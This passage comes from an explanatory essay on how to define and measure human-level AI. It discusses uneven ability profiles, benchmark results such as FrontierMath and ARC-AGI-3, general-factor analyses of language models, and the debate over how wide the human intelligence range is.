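People are also less impressed by a feat once machines can do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite chess, which people once regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect, and a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in late 2025, reports a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that people downgrade abilities to mere mechanical skill when machines acquire them, to preserve humanity's special status. A friend of the article's author suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

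If judges simply reported what impressed them, their rising standards could hide real progress. If half of the uneven AI's 600 feats stopped impressing anyone, its ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5 even though the AI had not changed. By this measure, AI might seem to stay near the human level for decades while its abilities rose far above it.

The countable version is less affected by people getting used to what machines can do, because a task counts as hard for as long as only 5% of people can do it. But human success rates can change. If most people stopped doing sums by hand, some easy tasks would no longer be easy. Testers could fix the list of tasks and the human results at one date, but they would then have to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train an AI on them.

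### Tests built to expose failures

A tester who looks for embarrassing failures can find enough to fill a test. Suppose an AI fails 2% of easy tasks, less than half the average person's rate. It would fail about 20 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random. But a tester who tried 50,000 easy tasks would find about 1,000 failures, and a test made only of those would make the AI look helpless.

Researchers can make picture-labelling programs give wrong labels by changing the pictures in ways too small for people to notice. Critics have taken these errors as proof that the programs don't understand what they are labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that we should expect a system with a very different design to fail in different places, and that such errors show only that it has blind spots. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general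 intelligence.

The ratio is unfair to machines because it counts their blind spots against them but doesn't count the ones that most people share. If an illusion fools 95% of people, seeing through it is a hard task, so falling for it never counts as an embarrassing failure. A machine that measured the two lines in the picture would score an impressive success.

Some proposed tests of human-level AI are designed to favour people. A reader's comment on the blog post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will reach parity with people by 2040. Interviewers ask a machine and three humans the same questions for two hours, choosing questions that should favour the humans. The machine succeeds if it outscores at least two of the three. The commenter, a physics graduate of a leading research university, was not at all confident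 of passing. A machine that passed would probably score well above the humans on questions chosen without that bias.

The opposite mistake is to count only the failures. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* discusses an earlier set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. It takes the low score as "clear evidence" that leading models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but adds that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. Strictly, both claims can't be true, because a pass must count in favour of human-level intelligence if a failure counts against it. Suppose someone gives a model a 10% chance of having human-level intelligence and a 20% chance of passing the test. If a failure would lower the first figure to 5%, a pass has to raise it to 30%, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. The post is easier to defend if it means only that a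 pass would not be enough to establish human-level intelligence.

### Mathematics and puzzles in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 resemble the two kinds of task. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of mathematics problems that are hard even for experts. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, called environments, are easy by comparison, since people can solve all of them.

AI has improved quickly at both. When Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated,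 meaning its problems were too easy to show differences between the best models.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses, ARC Prize's name for the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. Both results date from the same day, so the gap between them is not progress over time.

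ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models, which makes sense because it keeps conditions equal. The higher figure is arguably better for comparing models with people, since a person solving a puzzle can remember the reasoning behind the previous move.

The ratio of Astra's successes on Tier 4 to its shortfall on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness, the ratio is about 2.6 (97.6% divided by 37.3%). With the Provider Adapter harness, the shortfall is 0.1% and the ratio is 976. If we used this ratio to compare Astra with the average person, a change in how the model manages its memory would turn a moderate lead into an absurdly large one.

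Neither figure is a real ratio, even apart from that instability. Far fewer than 5% of people could solve a typical Tier 4 problem, so the average person would score close to zero and the human ratio would not be 1. People's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that 95% of people can solve each environment, because different people may have solved different ones. A score of 62.7% would mean that Astra failed 37.3% of the environments only if each one were scored as either solved or unsolved. The two benchmarks also cover only mathematics and abstract puzzles, and their makers chose problems that AI found difficult.

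The pair does support the narrower conclusion that a large gap in an AI's abilities can close quickly, at least when developers have a public benchmark to aim at. In March 2026, the best models failed almost completely at puzzles that people could solve, and six months later much or nearly all of that weakness was gone.

To calculate a real ratio, researchers would need to draw tasks from a wide range of human activities before seeing how any AI did on them. They would then test a representative group of adults and keep the tasks that about 5% or 95% of them could do. They would have to check those rates with a second group of adults, because some tasks would have met the 5% or 95% mark by luck. The AI and the people would also have to work under the same rules about time, tools and notes.

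## Why a human balance of abilities is unlikely by accident

The argument for the balance claim, that a machine is unlikely to have a human ability profile by accident, has four steps:

1. Evolution and the properties of neurons made people good at some things and bad at others.
2. Machines have a different origin and run on different hardware.
3. These differences help some abilities more than others.
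4. A machine will therefore not match people in one ability after another unless its builders aim for a match or copy one.

Step 3 is essential because if better hardware made a machine ten times as good as people at everything, its abilities would still have the same balance as a human's.

### Where the two profiles come from

Human abilities are uneven partly because some have been evolving for much longer than others. Yudkowsky argues that ancient adaptations are probably better optimised than recent ones, and that deliberate reasoning came last. Our ancestors never had to write programs, and he thinks people are not very good programmers even at their best.

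This history helps to explain Moravec's paradox, Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paradox as the finding that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Recognising a cup feels easy because the brain does a great deal of work we never notice, while long division feels hard because we have no special machinery for it.

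The 2002 paper lists advantages on both sides:

| Difference | People | Machines | Who gains, and at what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel processing | About 100 trillion synapses working at once | Far less raw computing power in 2002 | People, at perception and recognising patterns |
| Sequential speed | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Billions of steps a second | Machines, at calculation and long routine chains |
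| Attention | Boredom, distraction and a small short-term memory | Ordinary programs have none of these problems | Machines, at long and repetitive work |
| Access to their own workings | People cannot inspect or change their own neurons | An AI could inspect and change its own code | Machines, at finding and fixing their own faults |
| Sharing what they know | Speech and writing | Direct copying of memories and skills | Machines, at spreading a skill once one of them has it |
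| Senses | Fixed by evolution | Designers could add new ones, such as a sense for program code | Machines, at programming |

Yudkowsky warns that the strengths of ordinary programs may not carry over to real AI, which he thinks is no more a computer program than a person is a cell. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, supports this warning. It ran on chips that do exact arithmetic at enormous speed, but Morris and colleagues note that it was unreliable at simple sums. The list is therefore better evidence that AI and human abilities will differ than of where they will differ.

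### The odds of a match

Suppose there are ten abilities, and that a machine has a 0.2 chance of falling within the human range in each. If the abilities vary independently, the chance that all ten fall within the range is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is only an assumption. With a 0.5 chance for each ability, the odds improve to 1 in 1,024, and with 0.9 they are better than one in three. They also depend on how close a match has to be. Even at 0.2, a machine has about a 3% chance of being in the human range for at least five of the ten abilities, so a half-human profile would not be very surprising.

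The more serious problem is that multiplying the chances is only valid if the abilities vary independently. Yudkowsky does a similar calculation for a different purpose. If five genes for parts of the eye each had a 20% frequency and varied independently, only one animal in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Most animals do have complete eyes, because natural selection spreads the whole set of genes through a species.

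Abilities can improve together. Yudkowsky describes a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and says that a spike in an area such as learning tends to raise the rest of the surface. More computing power or better training data could also improve many abilities at once.

A simple model shows how much this matters. A machine's score in each of ten abilities is the sum of a part shared by all ten and a part specific to that ability. Both parts follow bell curves, and the human range covers the middle fifth of possible machine scores. The more of the variation in scores comes from the shared part, the higher the correlation between any two abilities.

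| Correlation between abilities | Chance that all ten are in the human range | The same chance if the shared part is exactly mid-range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 240 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | Certain |

The last column applies to a machine that has reached a human level overall. A complete match is hundreds of times more likely if abilities have a correlation of 0.75 than if they are independent, but it is still very unlikely. The model also makes a match more likely by putting the human range in the middle of the machine scores for every ability.

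### How far AI abilities rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find how much of the variation in scores a single underlying dimension, the general factor, can explain. In people, it typically explains 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Researchers have found a stronger general factor in language models. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 12 tests and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Krakauer gives their sample as 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using principal axis factoring. Krakauer used a related technique, principal component analysis, on the 19 models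 that had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and his first component explained 90%. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reports a single dominant factor in tests of Danish.

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), separated language models' capabilities into factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension, the largest factor, accounted for 33% of the variance that the tests shared, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). But the factors were correlated with each other (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning), so this result is compatible with a weaker general factor.

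Krakauer gives several reasons why the figures for models may be too high. New models are better than old ones at almost everything, which creates a correlation even between unrelated skills. When he removed the trend over time, the share of variance explained by his first component fell from 90% to 77%. Developers also train their models on much the same text and tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

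He suspects that the general factor has weakened since companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. After subtracting the general factor, he finds that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. However, subtracting a common factor from five tests that all depend on it equally would give an average of about −0.25 even if nothing else connected them.

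Suppose, then, that the true correlation is about 0.75. That still doesn't mean we can read a model's chance of a human profile from the table of odds, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another. Before the analysis, researchers rescale each benchmark by the average and spread of the models' own scores, which removes any information about how the models compare with people. An invented example shows the effect:

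| | Calculation | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 10 | 10 |
| Model A | 100 | 1 |
| Model B | 200 | 2 |
| Model C | 400 | 4 |

The two abilities are perfectly correlated across the three models, and one factor explains all of the variance. Yet relative to humans, every model is a hundred times better at calculation than at vision. If such a model could see as well as a person, it would calculate a hundred times better than a person. When all models share the same imbalance, a strong correlation makes a human balance of abilities less likely, because the imbalance persists as the models improve.

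AI models from different companies have shown the same uneven mix of abilities. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler adult intelligence test to six models from three companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People average 100 on the test's main scales. All six models scored above that on working memory (139 to 150) and verbal comprehension (114 to 145), but below it on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 on perceptual reasoning, and the other five scored between 50 and 58, below 99% of people.

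### Two routes that are not accidents

Brain emulation would copy the human balance of abilities by design. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. If it worked, it would have the original person's strengths and weaknesses, probably including boredom and a poor memory for long numbers. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but a working emulation would be an exception that the balance claim explicitly allows.

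An emulation might not keep a human balance of abilities for long, because it would run on a machine. Running it at ten times human speed would let it do a day's thinking in under two and a half hours, but a week-long experiment would still take a week. Its owners could also make thousands of copies or attach a calculator directly to it. Each of these changes would improve some abilities much more than others.

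The second route is training on human text, which is how developers make language models. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. People wrote most of this text, so a model that predicts it well has to reproduce much of what they know, how they argue and which mistakes they make. This brings the model's balance of abilities closer to a human one without anyone trying to copy a brain, though it doesn't settle whether human text also limits how capable a model can become.

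Training on human text copies human abilities only partially, because people don't write down much of what they do without words, such as keeping their balance or judging how hard to grip an egg. The text also comes from millions of people, so a model can learn a wider range of subjects and languages than any one person knows. Later training can improve a few abilities much more than the rest. Morris and colleagues suggest that one common method, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, may increase this unevenness because it improves performance on specific goals.

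Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested how much a puzzle's format matters by giving AI models the same algebra puzzles about balanced scales in words and in pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 61.5% of the puzzles in words but only 28.2% in pictures. The researchers suggest that such gaps may come from the models' architecture or from too little visual training data. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97.4% in both formats, so the gap on this task was not permanent for Gemini models.

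### Evidence of jaggedness

Researchers call this kind of unevenness jaggedness, and they measure it against human abilities, which are uneven too. Morris and colleagues point out that a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population would count as smooth.

The term became popular through a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used AI for realistic work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recounts that the AI substantially improved their performance on some tasks but worsened it on others that seemed similar. According to Morris and colleagues, how difficult a task seemed to people did not indicate whether the AI would help or hurt. Because the experiment measured consultants working with the AI of 2023, it is only indirect evidence about that AI's own abilities and is not evidence about current models.

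Later work has found other kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models did worse than smaller ones, where more reasoning steps lowered accuracy, and where performance collapsed as problems became more complex. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes rapid progress in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025. But VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as saying that models able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad "still can't reliably tell time". The article's title refers to AI agents' failure rate of about one in three on structured benchmarks.

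One cause of jaggedness may be that complex skills depend on simpler ones that a model has learned unevenly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) tests this in an artificial task where the researchers know every intermediate step. A neural network sees a series of boards, each with records that add up to five sums. To predict the category of the next board, it needs the category of the first sum and a setting carried over from earlier boards. As the network learned to make this prediction, it also learned to work out the sums, but unevenly, which explained part of its failures at prediction. Large models might fail in the same way, but this is hard to check because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps their tasks require.

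### AI as "strange intelligence"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain uneven because it differs from people at a deeper level. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Familiarity means similarity to us and comes in degrees, so a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. But even an octopus has a body, evolved by natural selection, and must find food and a mate. AI shares none of this, and they consider it the strangest intelligence people have met.

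They compare AI with flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. Their different wings achieve a similar result but suit different conditions. Similarly, a picture-labelling program may agree with people about almost every picture but reach its answers by another method. They cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to features of a picture that people can't see. So when a tiny change to a picture causes a wrong label, the error follows from how the program normally works.

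Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish outward familiarity, which is acting like us, from inward familiarity, which is doing so by the same mechanisms. This distinction makes their case for a strange ability profile less certain, because an ability profile describes only what a system can do, not how it does it. Language models work very differently from brains, but training on human text makes them act more like people. A strange mechanism therefore makes a strange ability profile likely but not certain.

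They also predict that people will probably keep outperforming AI at some things as long as the two have different architectures. This claim is stronger than the one about balance, and their argument supports it less well. A different design gives us reason to expect different weak points, but a machine could have a very unhuman profile of abilities without being worse than people at anything.

### Whether the gaps are closing

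Many known weaknesses of AI are shrinking, but there is little evidence that its profile is becoming more human. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index that could track this. For each task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, a measure of how much people vary:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They limit each result to between −3 and 3 so that one enormous strength doesn't dominate the index. The index, J, is the standard deviation of these limited values, so a model that is above people by the same amount at every task, or below them by the same amount at every task, has a J of 0.

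Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above both human baselines, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, so its J was only 0.91. J fell between the two models, but two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

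The limit of 3 also makes the index fall too easily. Suppose a model improves from 4 to 40 standard deviations above people in one ability and from 0 to 1 in another. Its J falls from 1.5 to 1, even though the gap between the two abilities has grown from 4 to 39.

The Gemini models tested by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues show both the progress and the measuring problem. The researchers wrote nine harder tests, because the models had reached the top of several human ones:

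| Test (% correct) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Matching a string of numbers | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string of numbers | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting numbers and letters | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Algebra in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
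| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | **67** | **38** | **20** |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call one visual ability largely stagnant. They tested it by asking models to spot what is missing from a picture. The first four of their six Gemini models scored between 53% and 63%, but the last two reached 69% and 80%, so the description fits the earlier models better.

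The gap between the best and worst abilities fell by more than two-thirds, but it had to fall once the strongest abilities reached 100%. The number strings have up to 1,600 items, while the human versions stop at eight or nine. This is not quite the memory test that people take, because the string stays in the model's prompt. Even so, a perfect score doesn't show how far a model exceeds people. The tests compare models with one another, so they can't show whether the gap between text and vision abilities has shrunk relative to human abilities.

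Measured on a human scale, however, AI abilities have become more uneven. In the ten-ability framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, the standard deviation across abilities rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, mainly because mathematics and reading reached the maximum score while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick also singles out memory as the weakness that has barely improved. The comparison of GPT models ends in 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

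Lists of what people still do better can quickly go out of date. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows AI ahead of experts on graduate-level science questions and on diagnosing published medical cases. It shows people ahead on several other benchmarks, but one of those AI scores dates from 2023. Its example of household chores, which robots still do much less reliably than people, fits Moravec's paradox well.

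Morris and colleagues expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, but they also describe the opposite view, that a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever it lacked. Yudkowsky's remark that a spike in learning raises other abilities gives this view some support. But neither process would lower the abilities that are already superhuman, so the result would not be a human balance.

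## Whether the human range is narrow

AI with a mix of abilities very unlike a human's could still stay near the human level overall for a long time. How long depends partly on how large the gap in ability is between an ordinary person and an exceptional one. Yudkowsky thinks the gap is tiny, and he argues this most famously by comparing Albert Einstein with a "village idiot".

### The Einstein comparison

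In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that the human range of intelligence is narrow compared with the range of possible minds. People picture a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other people. On his longer scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the rest is for possible minds such as a computer the size of a planet. He places the idiot and Einstein close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes may differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks". Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

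Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, adds a genetic argument that the human range is narrow. A complex organ needs many genes at once, so natural selection can build one only if almost everyone already has most of its parts. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky argues that all people likewise share the same mental machinery, and that intelligence tests measure small differences on top of it, like "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

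In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less human-centred point of view (passage reproduced on organism.earth). He concludes that AI will take much longer to get from a mouse's level to an average person's than from an average person's to Einstein's.

Two scenarios from the blogger Scott Alexander show how much the speed of the change depends on the width of the human range. In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, he imagines AI that gains two points of intelligence a year. It is as smart as a rat in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, an average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. For the last 50 of those years, some people are still smarter than the AI, and people can work with it as equals and test it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander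 writes that if Yudkowsky's diagram is right, AI might instead reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

The argument first infers from the similarity of human brains that the range of human intelligence is narrow, and then infers that AI will cross this range quickly. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts the first step but not the second. He agrees that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is very small compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. But he argues that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because gifts like his are rare, so engineers might find the small gap hard to cross. Davis also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, and thinks Bostrom's case for a fast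 crossing is much weaker without that assumption.

The first step has problems too. A reader commented on Overcoming Bias that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by this standard even the distance from a mouse to Einstein is tiny. Yudkowsky himself remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees, so brains that look alike can evidently have very different abilities. The genetic argument is stronger because it applies only within a species, but it shows only that people share a design, which does not imply that they all perform at nearly the same level.

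### Grace's broken rocket cars

Katja Grace of AI Impacts bases her reply on this difference between a design and its performance. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she argues that the smartest people may just have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design.

She imagines a motor enthusiast with a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look almost identical, but some reach a few hundred miles an hour while others barely move. The enthusiast is also building a new car, which is still slower than all of them. The similarity of the rocket cars does not mean that the new car will soon be as fast as the best of them once it reaches two miles an hour.

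An AI that performs like a severely impaired person is not necessarily close to performing like a healthy one, just as two slow cars can need very different amounts of work to become fast. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, so someone could fix it in an afternoon. The first home-made car to exceed two miles an hour contains hardly any of that work, and Grace puts the gap between it and a rocket car at about two centuries.

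Grace also takes the argument from similar brains to an extreme. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, but this didn't mean it was about to move quickly past living people.

Her other main argument is that people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Each generation brings new mutations, many of them harmful, and natural selection gradually removes them. The amount of variation settles where these two processes balance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that this balance depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm the average one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence. The difficulty of designing a better brain is not among these factors, so we can't infer it from the spread of human intelligence.

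Grace allows that the spread would be informative in one case, where the harm from a typical mutation closely matched the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She also says that human variation may have other causes, and that better knowledge of them might support a stronger conclusion. She claims only that harmful mutations could plausibly produce much of the variation on their own, which is enough to make the variation weak evidence about AI.

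Yudkowsky's genetic argument fits hers surprisingly well. If natural selection gives everyone the same complex machinery, faults in it are an obvious way for people to differ.

Two readers raised objections in the comments. One pointed out that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important feature of a living one. Grace agreed, but said her point was that intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that their overall structure doesn't reveal.

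The same reader suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design, and that the range of performance for one design might be wider than the human range. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that people have managed to build, and that with so much effort going into AI, it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies that they could easily fix. This answer is convincing for faults that are cheap to fix, but less so if the main fault is size, because developers could have a good design for years before they could afford to run a much larger version.

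The other reader suspected that AI with the vision of a mammal would be most of the way to superhuman AI. He doubted that evolution had strongly favoured intelligence between the first mammals and the first humans. If it hadn't, human brains can't work very differently from those of other mammals. He guessed that at least one chimpanzee in 10,000 might match a person with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns. Grace answered that AI could still take a long time to get from a chimpanzee's level to Einstein's if the human range was wide. But she granted that if evolution had done little to improve intelligence, the best chimpanzee and the best human should be fairly close, because the gap between them would come from better design rather than damage.

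The reader also thought that general intelligence might be of little use to an animal until it was nearly human. Grace replied that, if so, animals would tend to have either a lot of it or none, as with flight, but they seem to have every level in between. The reader also expected one major insight to supply what AI lacked. Grace knew of very few cases in any technology where a single insight had produced sudden progress. She had found about five sudden jumps equivalent to at least 15 years of ordinary progress.

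Grace's reply removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, the similarity of people's brains, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI might still cross the range quickly for other reasons.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts records showing that chess programs took decades to cross the human range. In a 2017 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, he looked for an explanation that fits both the argument and the records.

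He first argues that harmful mutations might explain why people differ, but not why the differences are so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. This objection doesn't weaken Grace's argument, because she was showing only that human variation is a poor guide to engineering.

He then considers whether brains are so specialised that they have to do tasks like chess in a roundabout way. He compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one inside the game out of blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player might be using the brain in a similar way, while a master uses much more of its power. If so, the worst human players would be almost as bad as possible, and the human range would cover most of the scale.

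Alexander rejects this as a general explanation because of driving. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, but driverless cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. This is weak evidence because it was his impression of a single technology in 2017. The explanation remains plausible for chess and mental arithmetic.

Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and only their average falls within the human range. In 2017, driverless cars reacted faster than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Alexander doesn't doubt that this happens, but is surprised that the average falls within the human range so often.

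His readers suggested that this is because people compare themselves with computers only in fields where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Another reader objected that this doesn't explain why machines take so long to cross the human range in the fields we do compare. But choosing fields in this way can also make crossings look longer than they usually are. If AI takes 40 years to cross the human range in one field and two years in another, someone who checks both at a random date is 20 times as likely to find AI within the range in the slower field.

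The explanation Alexander finds hardest to dismiss is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between humans are enormous. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same pace, it would need another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more to reach Einstein.

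These scores are invented, and the real measurements Alexander looks at are inconclusive. One is the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if measured by subtraction (5 versus 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of three versus a factor of five).

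He also compares brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, a spread of 450. The smallest of these brains was 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest in his range for chimpanzees. But volume is a poor measure of intelligence, and a mutation can make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper leaves some room for Alexander's view. Competition among early humans may have depended on brains much more than competition among other animals did. Yudkowsky accepts that, if so, the distance in mind design from *Homo erectus* to modern humans could be significant even compared with the distance from a mouse to *Australopithecus*.

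AI could still cross a wide range quickly. Alexander notes that if evolution took people so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that AI progress up to 2017 had not looked like this, since better chess programs and driverless cars took a lot of work.

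### What "narrow" means in chess

AI Impacts distinguishes the range of human performance from the range of work needed to build machines that match it. Even for performance alone, whether the range is narrow depends on the unit. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive, and takes this as a sign that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. This is right if we measure distance by subtraction, because 1 to 10 is nine times as far as 0 to 1. But if we count in tenfold steps, 1 to 10 is a single step, while 0 is infinitely far below 1.

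Chess is a good test case because it has a standard measure of skill, the Elo rating. AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. It estimates that programs took roughly 40 years to improve from 1300 to 2800. The chart behind this estimate was made before programs reached 2800, so its last part was a projection, but AI Impacts says the projection was approximately correct.

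Elo ratings predict results. If a player's opponent is rated d points higher, the player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 1300 would therefore expect about 0.018% of the points against a player rated 2800. The share of points that a player drops against a fixed opponent serves as a simple error rate. The table assumes that the machines running the programs doubled in computing power every 18 months, the rate Yudkowsky gave in 2002.

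| Unit | At 1300 | At 2800 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1300 | 2800 | 1,500 points |
| Points dropped against a 2800 player | 99.98% | 50% | A factor of 2 |
| Points dropped against a 1300 player | 50% | 0.018% | A factor of about 2,800 |
| Computing power at the time | 1 | About 100 million | About 27 doublings |
| Years of AI progress | 0 | About 40 | About 40 years |

The human range in chess looks narrow if we count errors against a champion and enormous if we count them against a weak player. Better programs also contributed to the 1,500-point gain over those 40 years, so the figure for computing power isn't the amount needed to achieve it. A modest computer is enough if the program is good enough. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was far stronger than Kasparov while running only 2.8 billion operations a second.

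Human players cover the same range with very similar brains. The largest brain in Alexander's sample was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest, a difference of about half a doubling. The blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* calls this puzzling, because AI models usually need a large increase in size or training data to modestly reduce their loss, a measure of how badly they predict. If brains worked the same way, such small differences in size should hardly affect what people can do.

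The post suggests that two explanations probably account for most of the puzzle. One is that a small improvement in prediction might make many more tasks possible, in which case people would be close in loss but far apart in the number of tasks they can do. The other is that harmful mutations might make signals in the brain noisier without making the brain smaller. Psychologists may also make the differences look larger than they are by leaving out tasks that everybody or nobody can do. The post considers it less likely that some people's brains have a fundamentally better architecture.

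If mutations are the main cause of differences in intelligence, even the smartest people probably carry some that lower their intelligence. According to the post, a brain with the same design but none of these mutations would then be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### Width divided by speed

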